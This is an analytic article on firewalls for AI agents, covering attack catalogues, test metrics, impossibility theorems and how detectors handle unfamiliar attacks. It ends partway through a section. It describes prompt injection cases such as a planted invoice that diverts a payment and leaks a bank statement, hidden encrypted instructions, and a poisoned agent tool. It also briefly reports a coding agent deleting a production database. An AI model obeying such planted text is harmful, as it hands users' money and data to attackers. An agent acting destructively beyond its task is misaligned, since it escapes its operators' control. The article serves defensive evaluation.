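# Firewalls for AI agents and unknown attacks: what blocking a fixed list of attack classes can and cannot show

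## What is a firewall for AI agents, and what is an attack catalogue?

A firewall for AI agents is software outside the language model that inspects what an agent reads and does, and blocks or rewrites whatever it classifies as an attack. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, so besides returning text as a chatbot does, it can query a database, run a command, read an inbox or send money. Developers build and test many of these firewalls against an attack catalogue, which is a fixed list of named kinds of attack, and some vendors advertise that no attack on the list got through. It is much less clear what a buyer can conclude from such a result about attacks outside the list.

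An agent works in a loop. The software around the model combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps into one text. The model continues that text and may include a tool call, such as a request to open the inbox. The software runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends the extended text back to the model.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill. The agent opens the inbox and finds what looks like the supplier's invoice. The sender has planted instructions in it for the agent to pay a different account and forward the user's latest bank statement. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user, from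 indirect injection, in which the model takes in the text from another data source. The invoice is an indirect injection, and the user is its victim. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a similar attack, a variant of the EchoLeak exploit against Microsoft's Copilot. A user asks for a summary of an email thread, and a hidden line in the thread turns the task into sending earlier messages and attachments to an outsider.

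The attack is possible because the model receives everything as one sequence of text. Markers separate the user's request from the email, but the model has only a learned tendency to treat the request as commands and the email as data, and no mechanism forces it to do so. Databases solved the equivalent problem by letting a programmer pass a customer's name through a separate channel, so the database never runs the name as a command. Training can strengthen the model's tendency. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Meta's agent firewall, discusses a 2024 method that trains a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and finds that it mitigates prompt injection without eliminating it. The trained model still broke the ranking in a significant number of cases when the format of the input changed in harmless ways.

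### Four points at which a firewall can act

The first point is the text the user sends to the model. The simplest way to check it is with pattern rules, which are fixed expressions that match wording typical of attacks, such as a demand to disregard earlier instructions. Another way is to use a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to score text as hostile or harmless. LlamaFirewall uses a classifier called PromptGuard 2, whose larger version has 86 million parameters and is small enough to run in real time. A second language model can also judge the request, though more slowly, and a fixed permission policy can determine who may send requests to the agent. None of these checks helps with the bill, because the user's request is honest and rightly passes.

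The planted instruction arrives at the second point, in the output of the email tool. LlamaFirewall runs the same classifier on tool output and drops a flagged document before the model reads it. How much the classifier catches depends on how broadly its builders define an attack. The first version of PromptGuard targeted hijacked goals in general. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that it raised too many false alarms, because a classifier without information about what the user wants cannot tell a hostile request from an ordinary one. For example, honest suppliers also send notices of changed bank details. The second version targets only explicit attack techniques.

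A judge can go further than a classifier on tool output because it can weigh a suspicious phrase against its context. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a firewall that combines a judge with pattern rules, for agents that run on the OpenClaw gateway. The rules score each document first, and the judge sees only those with scores in the middle range, so it can't correct the rules when a score is very high or low. Li found harmless documents about security that scored too high to reach the judge, and an attack that the rules score as harmless wouldn't reach it either. The judge is used selectively to save time. In Li's tests, the slowest 5% of cases took over 12 seconds with the judge connected, and a fraction of a millisecond or more without it. A permission policy can limit which sources the agent reads, but it helps little here because an agent that pays bills, for example, still has to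 read them.

If the email gets through, the model proposes a tool call, in this case a transfer with an amount and an account number. This call is the third point at which a firewall can act, and the last before money moves. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a firewall for this point alone. Aegis extracts every string from the call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns in seven categories, including database commands injected into a query, shell commands and paths to sensitive files. It then checks the call against policies set by the operator, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. A transfer to a well-formed account number contains little that such patterns could match.

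LlamaFirewall uses a judge at this point. Its AlignmentCheck component, which Meta labels experimental, uses a large language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for. Forwarding a bank statement should stand out because the user didn't request it. The diverted payment is harder to detect because the user did request a payment. A permission policy that lets the agent pay only accounts the customer has approved would block the transfer, whatever the email said. The policy only checks whether an action is permitted, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack as rules, classifiers and judges do.

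The fourth point is outgoing data, in this case the bank statement. PRISM scans outgoing messages for the patterns of known secrets, such as access tokens, and also blocks a message if earlier suspicious signals have raised the conversation's risk score too high. Li concedes that the scan covers only known credential formats, and a bank statement contains none. A classifier trained on financial documents or a judge given the user's request might do better. A policy could restrict outgoing mail to the supplier's address.

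### What a catalogue entry looks like

Two catalogues are the usual references for attacks on agents. One comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the catalogue's current edition, for 2026, and named a real exploit or incident for six of its ten entries.

| Code | Entry | What goes wrong |
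|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Text that the agent reads replaces the user's goal with an attacker's |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials that go beyond its task |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party tool or agent brings in hidden behaviour |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
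| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in the agent's memory steers later tasks |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One false signal spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident falsehood leads a person to approve a harmful action |
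| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own |

In the slides by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, each entry has a short definition, an explanation of how the harm happens, an example and an impact. For Agent Goal Hijack, the example is the email thread described above, and the impact is data theft without the victim clicking anything.

Not every entry is an attack. The example for Cascading Failures is a monitoring agent that mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack and sets off shutdowns across a network. This can happen through the model's own error. The example for Rogue Agents is a coding agent at the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. A firewall that inspects messages and tool calls has no single kind of message or call to block under such headings, so a claim that a product blocks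 all ten entries uses the word "block" loosely.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains the other catalogue, ATLAS, which is much finer-grained. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker does it). *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security company Expel last updated in August 2026, lists 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. These numbers change because MITRE now issues a release every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Prompt injection has the code AML.T0051, a definition of a few sentences and its own sub-techniques. The fraudulent bill belongs under AML.T0051.001. MITRE's definition, in *Indirect*, covers any malicious prompt that reaches the model through a separate data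 channel, whether as text or other media, and whether or not it is hidden from the user.

An attack class is a kind of attack listed in a catalogue, such as Agent Goal Hijack. A technique is a method of carrying it out, such as indirect prompt injection. An attack instance is one concrete attempt, such as a particular email sent to a particular customer. Testers can only run instances. When they report that a firewall blocks a class, they are generalising from the instances they tried to everything the definition covers, and the definition of indirect prompt injection does not limit the language, the wording or where the attack is hidden.

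OWASP (2025) presents the agentic list as a "clear starting point" for reducing risk, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues add the aim of a shared language. OWASP (2026) maps its companion list, on language-model applications in general, to both the agentic list and ATLAS, so that teams using different vocabularies can talk to each other. MITRE (2023) offers ATLAS for informing analysts and developers, assessing threats, planning red-team exercises (staged attacks by a defender's own people) and reporting new attacks. An incomplete list can serve all these purposes, and the stated uses do not include proving that a product covers every attack. Firewall builders also choose which listed attacks to address. Li writes that PRISM addresses only the subset of attacks that a layer attached to a gateway can realistically mediate.

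### How testers score a firewall

Testers usually report three rates. Suppose they send 200 fraudulent bills to the agent, and 10 of them get the attacker money or data. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is 5%. The testers also run 1,000 legitimate tool calls, and the firewall blocks 20 of them, for a false positive rate of 2%. Finally, they give the agent 100 legitimate tasks with no attack present. It completes 76 without the firewall and 70 with it. Benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes behind the firewall, is 70%, six points below the rate without it.

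A small false positive rate can cause a large loss of utility, because one blocked call may make a whole task fail. If a firewall wrongly blocks each call with independent probability 2%, the probability that a twenty-call task has no wrongly blocked calls is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about one such task in three has at least one.

Chennabasappa and colleagues measured attack success and utility on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with attacks planted in tool output. With no firewall, 17.6% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 47.7% of their tasks. PromptGuard 2 alone cut attack success to 7.5% with almost no loss of utility. Adding AlignmentCheck lowered attack success to 1.75% and utility to 42.7%. More than four in five attacks failed without a firewall, so a low attack success rate is partly due to the underlying model. Readers need the rate without the firewall to know how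 much the firewall contributed.

This was a static test, in which the attacks were fixed before anyone examined the firewall. The team replayed stored records of ten language models working under the same style of attack, and they caution that the benchmark covers a narrow class of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the firewall responds and revises the attack. Replaying stored records cannot test this because the recorded attacks do not change.

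In results Li calls preliminary, the full version of PRISM blocked 42 of 44 attacks (95.5%) and 5 of 36 legitimate cases (13.9%) in a hand-written test set. Without its policy component, it blocked only 24 of the attacks. The other 18 that the full version blocked were abuses of tools, such as calls by unauthorised users, which a fixed policy could refuse without checking for hostile intent. The 95.5% therefore combines two quite different abilities, and it would have been lower on a test set with fewer tool abuses.

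Aegis has the cleanest result of the three firewalls, blocking all 48 attack instances that Yuan and colleagues ran against it. It also blocked six of 500 legitimate tool calls, all ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition. A bypass is an attack instance that passes the firewall and achieves its goal, so there were no bypasses on this suite. Yuan and colleagues derived the instances from techniques that OWASP and earlier benchmarks document, and six of the suite's seven categories also appear in the firewall's own table of patterns. They acknowledge that the evaluation covers known categories and that the pipeline may miss new variants. Anyone who sells a firewall on a count like this one leaves out that limit and claims that the agent is protected because the firewall blocked every class on the list.

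## Why does blocking every listed attack not cover unlisted ones?

A seller can't conclude that an agent is protected just because the firewall blocked every attack in a test. That conclusion requires two assumptions that the test doesn't establish. The first is that a firewall that blocks the tested attacks in a class will block the rest of that class. The second is that a firewall that blocks every listed class will also block attacks outside the list.

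Blocking some attacks in a class shows that a firewall blocks the whole class only if the tested attacks are representative, meaning that the firewall treats the untested ones the same way. Sometimes this is safe to assume. If a firewall refuses every transfer above €1,000, a few large transfers are enough to confirm that the rule works, because the rule checks the feature that defines the class. The assumption is much weaker when a firewall looks for typical wording and the class has none, as with indirect prompt injection. Blocking seven hostile emails in English is poor evidence that the firewall would block an eighth in Portuguese. Seven is a realistic number, since Yuan and colleagues ran 48 attacks in seven categories against Aegis, or about seven per category.

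Blocking every listed attack guarantees protection against all attacks only if the list is complete, meaning that every attack that could succeed against the agent belongs to a listed class. Even if Aegis's patterns caught everything in their seven categories, the diverted payment could still pass them because it looks like any other transfer. Running listed attacks against the firewall provides no evidence about whether the list is complete, because that depends on what attackers can do to a particular agent. A complete list can also become incomplete without any change to the firewall, for example when the operator gives the agent a new tool.

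Let A be the set of all attacks that would succeed against the unprotected agent, C₁ to Cₖ the listed classes, and Tᵢ the instances of class Cᵢ that the testers tried. The test shows that the firewall blocks everything in T₁ to Tₖ. Representativeness extends this result from each Tᵢ to all of Cᵢ. Completeness is the claim that A lies inside C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ. If some attacks in A fall outside these classes, the firewall may still stop some of them, but the test doesn't show how many.

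Adding a last entry for "any other attack" would make a catalogue complete by definition, but it would not make the firewall block any more attacks. To test that entry, somebody has to choose examples, and they can only choose attacks they have already thought of. These examples can't be assumed to represent the rest of the entry, because the attacks in it have nothing in common except that they fit no other entry. Blocking the examples is therefore no reason to expect the firewall to block the others.

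This problem is milder for broad categories. OWASP's Agent Goal Hijack covers almost any text that redirects an agent, so it leaves out few attacks of that type, but no tester can sample it well. The narrower techniques in ATLAS are easier to sample, but more attacks can fall outside all of them.

### The older argument against listing threats

Security engineers argued about lists of threats long before there were AI agents. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Ranum (2005), who invented an early type of network firewall, criticised "Enumerating Badness", the habit of listing known threats and blocking them. He thought this had been reasonable when there were about 15 well-known ways to break into a network and an engineer could think about each one. By the time he wrote, a typical antivirus product recognised over 75,000 viruses, and some industry analysts counted 200 to 700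 new threats a month. His own computer had only about 30 legitimate programs, so he argued that it would be far easier to list those and let nothing else run, which is a form of default deny. This would also stop viruses that hadn't been written yet, since they wouldn't be on the list of allowed programs.

The best argument for still using a list is that most real attacks repeat known ones, because copying an attack takes much less effort than inventing one. A list can therefore stop much of the hostile traffic with a quick comparison. Suppose that 95 of every 100 hostile emails reaching an agent are copies of listed attacks. A pattern rule could remove those 95 almost instantly and leave five for slower checks that need more computation. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a blog post on Ranum's essay, accepts lists "in helper roles for spot fixes" but rejects them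 as the primary defence.

A high share of repeats in today's traffic is a good reason to keep a list, but it doesn't show how well the firewall will do against the remaining attacks. A list helps a lot if an operator mostly faces mass-produced attacks. It helps less against a thief who has picked out one company's payment system, because that thief has good reason to try something the list's authors haven't seen.

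Ranum's comparison only partly applies to agents. An operator can list an agent's tools, and perhaps the few hundred accounts it may pay, but not every legitimate email it will receive. Legitimate inputs are therefore as hard to list as malicious ones.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Ranum complained that relying on lists for security takes a lot of effort and still misses attacks. Several theorems go further and rule out a perfect filter of any kind, whether or not it uses a list.

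Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus by its ability to infect, which means changing another program so that it carries a copy of the virus, whether exact or altered. He asked whether any procedure could examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it is a virus. Suppose such a procedure, D, exists. An attacker can then write a program that runs D on itself, infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus, and infects other programs if D classifies it as harmless. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case correctly. The proof assumes that programs can carry out any computation, including running the detector, and that the detector must be right about every program.

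Cohen applied the same argument to altered copies of a virus. No procedure can always decide whether two versions of a program are equivalent, because each version could run the procedure and then act to contradict its result. In a review of such results, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list matching malware samples against a given set of templates as undecidable. Even a complete list of attack classes would therefore not guarantee that a detector recognises every instance of them. Cohen pointed out that some scheme can be found to detect any particular virus, though no scheme detects them all.

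Although an agent firewall mostly reads text rather than programs, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, extended the argument about viruses to filters that judge the meaning of a language model's output. They relied on Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about the input-output behaviour of arbitrary programs. Since models write programs, no filter can always tell whether a program written by a model is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and real models have bounded inputs and outputs.

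A second theorem covers outputs of bounded length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its output by any reversible rule the user describes, and that the filter has no information about which rule, if any, the user can reverse. It also assumes that a disguised version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the recipient can recover the original. Suppose the filter's owner permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some reversible rule swaps it with a forbidden one. "The meeting is at noon" could therefore be a stolen password in disguise, so the filter must block it. The same is true of every other permitted text, so the owner has to forbid everything or permit everything.

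The proof departs furthest from practice by allowing any pairing of texts as a rule. As Glukhov and colleagues note, a real attacker often doesn't know which outputs the filter permits and has to rely on a general method such as encryption. Models also make mistakes when they follow complicated rules, although a model with a code interpreter may not. The result also requires a recipient who can undo the disguise. In the invoice example, that recipient is the thief who receives the bank statement, so the theorem applies to the check of outgoing data. It has little bearing on the payment, because the bank has to receive a real account number.

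Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that check a prompt before the model reads it. Their main theorem assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. They think this is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to make the filter trustworthy. The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts are highly varied, that the filter must accept them with high probability, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a quick way to seal a message so that nobody else can open it without a long computation.

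The puzzle in the proof uses repeated squaring. It consists of a number n, which is the product of two secret primes p and q, and a random number r. The solution is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Anyone can find it by repeatedly squaring and taking the remainder, starting from r and doing this t times in all. The cryptographic assumption is that nobody can find it substantially faster without p and q, even with many computers working in parallel. Whoever made the puzzle knows p and q and can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

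The imagined attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with a key derived from the solution, which produces what look like random digits. A language model uses random digits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker supplies these digits to a model that generates innocent prompts. The result is an ordinary-looking prompt that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from a genuine one. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, performs the t squarings (which the filter does not have time to do), decrypts the instruction and follows it.

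Ball and colleagues constructed the target model for their proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They proved that such models can exist but did not find one on sale. They argue that in cryptography, flaws that first looked artificial have later enabled real attacks. Their example is a weakness in Ethereum contracts that an attacker used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the attack is.

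They also proved a theorem about output filters that holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, they construct both the model and the standard of harm so that recognising a harmful output requires solving a puzzle too hard for the filter. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Many harmful actions by agents are easy to recognise. For example, a firewall can quickly compare a payee's account number with a list of approved accounts.

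None of these theorems rules out a filter that blocks everything, since such a filter misses no attacks. If Cohen's D labels every program a virus, its error on the self-contradicting program is a false alarm, and no infection follows. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem lets the owner forbid every output, and Ball and colleagues had to exclude the reject-everything filter by requiring that innocent prompts pass. The theorems show that no filter can perfectly separate attacks from legitimate traffic, but they leave open the possibility of achieving safety by accepting false positives. Cohen himself suggested tolerating false alarms, along with some misses, to catch a large number of viruses. Many companies would accept a firewall that holds one in fifty harmless payments for a human to approve.

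The theorems also don't establish a failure rate for any real product. A detector fails Cohen's standard whether it errs on one program in a trillion or on half of them. The results apply to classifiers and judges as much as to pattern rules, so they don't count against catalogues in particular.

### How far the catalogues lag

The growth of the catalogues is more direct evidence that they are incomplete. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the release notes for ATLAS, introduces a grade for the evidence behind each technique. The lowest grade, Feasible, means the technique has worked in a research setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Somebody has to make a technique work before ATLAS can grade it, so ATLAS necessarily lags behind the first people to discover an attack.

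The table gives the size of ATLAS at four dates. The first two counts come from MITRE's *October 2021* and its 2025 release notes. The third comes from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI that relays MITRE's change log, and the last comes from Expel's guide.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 47 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 112 |
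| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 140 |
| August 2026 | 101 | 77 | 178 |

The total rose by 66 entries, or 59%, in the eleven months to August 2026. Cunningham and Dotter attribute more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a single MITRE project, which finished a phase of work with the April 2026 release. OWASP's agentic list can't grow this way because it is a top ten. OWASP can make room for a new kind of attack only by widening, merging or replacing entries, so the list's constant length doesn't show that the threats have stayed the same.

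Some of the growth in ATLAS comes from editing and finer division. It had 16 tactics in October 2021, 15 in September 2025 and 16 again two months later, while the number of techniques kept rising. Splitting a tactic in two adds a heading without adding an attack. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), MITRE made such a split in April 2026 in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, when it divided Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

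Eight of the 15 additions to ATLAS in September 2025 are sub-techniques. Seven of these subdivide techniques added in the same release, and the other subdivides prompt injection. The remaining seven additions are techniques, and some of them are familiar attacks applied to agents, such as taking credentials from an agent's configuration. AI Agent Context Poisoning, which resembles OWASP's Memory and Context Poisoning, is more plausibly a new kind of attack, because the harm can come in a later task. A firewall tested only on attacks with an immediate effect has not been tested on this delayed harm.

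AI Service API, a catalogue entry from late 2025, is also more than a subdivision of an existing one. Vectra AI links it to SesameOp, a backdoor that was in use before the entry was added. Its operators sent hidden commands through an AI assistant's legitimate interface, so their traffic blended in with normal use.

The delay can be short. MITRE (2026) investigated four incidents and demonstrations involving the OpenClaw agent, dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026, and reported seven new techniques on 9 February. MITRE describes the seven as unique to OpenClaw but adds that all the techniques in the investigation had precedents elsewhere, so "new" may mean little more than new to the catalogue. In one demonstration, researchers put a poisoned add-on for the agent in a public registry. The following month, MITRE added the entry *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* to ATLAS. The tool it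 describes may carry a prompt injection, so the entry partly combines two older ones, prompt injection and supply-chain compromise. A firewall that checks emails for injections but never inspects tools would still miss this attack.

Suppose a vendor had tested a firewall in September 2025 against every entry then in ATLAS. The test would have included at most 112 of the 178 entries in the August 2026 catalogue, leaving at least 66 (37%) untested. The firewall might well have blocked many of the attacks under the newer entries, particularly where MITRE had only subdivided an old one, but nobody could have known that from the September result.

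## How well do detectors catch attacks that are new to them?

Testers can measure how well a detector handles unlisted attacks by withholding some attacks from its builders until the final test. They then compare the detection rate (the share of attacks flagged) on the withheld attacks with the rate on attacks the builders had seen. A class is called held-out when testers withhold every attack in it. The attacker in such a test doesn't need to know anything about the detector, because a new attack may get through by looking unlike the ones the builders used.

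### Intrusion detection in 1998 and 1999

Security researchers ran tests of this kind in the 1990s on intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers and network traffic for signs of a break-in. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran two evaluations sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the first, from 1998. The laboratory built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base, with simulated secretaries and programmers sending mail and browsing the web, and launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, then ran the systems on two weeks of unlabelled traffic, which included attack types that had not appeared before.

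The laboratory compared detection rates at ten false alarms a day, because analysts can't keep up with a system that raises hundreds. On attack types from the training weeks, the top two systems in each of the four categories averaged between 63% and 93%. On new types, the rate fell below 25% for denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt a machine or service, and for remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine. The rates for old and new attacks did not differ significantly for probes, which scan a network for weak points, or for user-to-root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers.

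Lippmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the new attacks had in common with the old ones. The new probes used the same network services as the old ones. The new user-to-root attacks exploited different weaknesses, but many still opened a command session with administrator privileges, so a system that looked for such sessions could catch them. The new remote-to-local attacks used other services and mechanisms, so the existing rules had little to match. A detector can therefore catch an unlisted attack if it reuses part of a listed one. It can also miss a listed attack after a small change, as most systems did with a variant of a known attack that differed only in downloading smaller files.

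One system in the 1998 evaluation worked without a list of attacks. It learned which sequences of actions were normal for certain system programs and raised an alarm when a sequence looked unusual. On the one machine that kept detailed audit records, it detected all 22 user-to-root attacks, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. That is a good result for one category of attack on one machine, but it doesn't show that the method would work as well on an agent's much more varied inputs.

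The second evaluation focused on new attacks. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that eight groups took part and that the training data included only a few of the new attack types. The best system in each category, again at ten false alarms a day, had an average detection rate of 72% for old attacks carried out without disguise and 19% for new ones. For ten of the 58 attack types, no system detected any instance.

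Even 19% is probably higher than a buyer of any one system could have expected. The laboratory picked the best system for each category after seeing the results, and it didn't penalise systems for missing attacks they weren't designed to detect.

The systems missed some attacks that were visible in the recorded traffic because nobody had written a rule for them. Some scans were too slow to reach a rule's alarm threshold. Other attacks used a network protocol that the system didn't monitor, so improving its existing rules wouldn't have helped. The groups also had little experience with the logs of Windows NT, which the evaluation included for the first time. Some misses may therefore have been due more to the unfamiliar operating system than to the novelty of the attacks.

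McHugh argued in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that some of the methods in both evaluations were questionable and may have biased the results, and that the laboratory had published relatively little about how it validated its test data. His criticisms are a good reason not to treat 72% or 19% as the detection rate on a real network. The gap between them is somewhat more trustworthy, because the old and new attacks ran against the same background traffic. But it still depends on which new attacks the laboratory chose, since others might have been more like the old ones.

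### Guardrail models on unfamiliar prompts

The closest modern equivalent is a test of guardrail models, which are language models trained to classify prompts as safe or harmful. They are designed mainly to catch harmful requests from a chatbot's user, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Instructions hidden in an agent's email aren't their main target, but they are the same kind of software as the classifiers and judges in agent firewalls.

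*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the published prompts, classifying 91.0% of them correctly, but it classified 33.8% of the new prompts correctly.

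These figures measure accuracy, which counts harmless prompts passed as well as harmful prompts blocked. Scores therefore depend on the mix of prompts, which differs between the two sets. Going by Young's totals, the published set contained 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new set contained 135 harmful and 10 harmless ones. A model that passed everything would catch no attacks but still score 38% on the published set and 7% on the new one. We can work out the share of attacks each model caught from Young's other results, to within a few points. The last two columns of the table show ranges because Young gives no separate score for the ten harmless new prompts.

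| Model | Accuracy, published prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Attacks caught, published | Attacks caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

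The three strongest models caught far fewer of the new attacks, but LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about the same share of attacks in both sets. Its accuracy still fell by 26 points, almost entirely because the new set has fewer harmless prompts.

Young argues that guardrails should be judged mainly by their ability to generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had the smallest fall, may be a better choice where new attacks are likely. It caught more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard-8B, but it caught only about half of the attacks in each set and wrongly refused 25.7% of harmless prompts. Because a detector can show a small fall if it already misses many familiar attacks, the detection rate on new attacks, reported with the false positive rate, is more useful to a buyer than the size of the fall.

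The new prompts also differed from the published ones in ways other than novelty. Many published prompts openly ask for something harmful, such as malware. In one of the new prompts, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. An honest contractor might ask the same question, so a guardrail could fail on this prompt even if its builders had seen hundreds like it. Young acknowledges that the prompts may be biased towards styles that were expected to succeed, and gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for the new set. The models may have done well on the published prompts because they had been trained on them, but Young could not establish this.

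In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a more recent test, Munirathinam (2026) evaluates prompt-shield, an open-source prompt injection detector that he develops himself. He ran its pattern rules on three public benchmarks, none of which he had used to design them. The rules detected 64.0% of 200 attacks in the first, 55.2% of 5,968 in the second and 85.2% of 2,108 in the third.

A new dataset can still consist mostly of familiar kinds of attack. Across the three benchmarks, the rules caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly told the model to override its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data. They caught only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections, which lacked the usual wording. A benchmark's overall detection rate therefore depends heavily on how many of its attacks use familiar phrases. The fraudulent electricity bill could easily belong to the subtler group, since a notice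 of changed bank details doesn't need to tell the model to override anything.

Munirathinam also tested a component that looks for abrupt changes in writing style, since planted text may not match the document around it. On his own synthetic test set, it had a perfect F1 score of 1.000. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. He then ran the component on 50 business documents that he had not used to design it. Thirty of them contained an attack, and it caught none, so its F1 fell to 0.000. A combination of this component, a second new detector and the pattern rules caught 22 of the 30 attacks, and its F1 of 0.815 implies two false alarms on the 20 harmless documents. Fifty documents generated from templates are a small sample, but they were enough to show that the component's perfect score was a poor guide to how it would perform outside the original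 test set.

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) gives a small example from robotics. The robot reads text on objects through a camera and passes it to a language model, which decides where the robot should move. The robot's firewall, like PRISM, sends text to a judge only if its pattern rules flag it as suspicious. No attack using known patterns succeeded, and the firewall let through all 20 harmless commands. Dorzhiev then altered the attacks in 19 ways and ran each version 30 times. The altered attacks succeeded in 58 of 570 trials (10.2%).

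All 58 successes came from two of the 19 versions, one of which succeeded in all 30 trials and the other in 28. The other 17 never succeeded, so the 10.2% average isn't the chance that any given attack will work. An attacker who happens on a version that works can keep using it. The judge never saw the two successful versions, because the pattern rules classified them as clean. Dorzhiev designed the altered attacks to evade the firewall, so they are a harder test than attacks that are merely new. The firewall also didn't inspect data from the robot's range sensor, a weakness like the unmonitored protocols in the DARPA evaluation. False sensor readings misled the one model tested on them in every trial.

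The detection rates in these studies can't be ranked against one another. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of guardrails, notes that published evaluations differ widely in their datasets, metrics and methods. Comparisons within a single study are safer if the old and new attacks are similarly difficult.

### A detector followed through ten months of jailbreaks

In practice, new attacks reach a detector gradually, mixed with old ones. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

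This decline is much smaller than Qwen3Guard's, partly because the later months still included old attacks. Of the 3,900 jailbreaks, 3,000 came from only 76 distinct texts on a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues simulated the use of these texts by drawing ten a day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and combined them with different harmful requests. An old text that stayed popular could therefore keep appearing for months. The researchers also limited the dataset to jailbreaks that were written by people, sent in a single message and reusable for many requests, and found that these changed slowly.

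The researchers tested a larger change with two families of computer-generated jailbreaks that were absent from the dataset. Their improved detector, which they had retrained every week, caught 10% of the attacks in one family and 14% in the other, counting only attacks that got a harmful answer from the model. The same detector caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the main dataset, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. A high detection rate on new attacks that resemble earlier ones is therefore little guide to how well a detector will catch new attacks built in a different way.

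### Can fast updates close the gap?

A vendor could accept all of this and reply that no firewall goes nine months without an update. When a new attack appears, the vendor adds it to the training data or writes a rule for it. The catalogue is always incomplete, but customers receive each update within days, so no gap lasts long.

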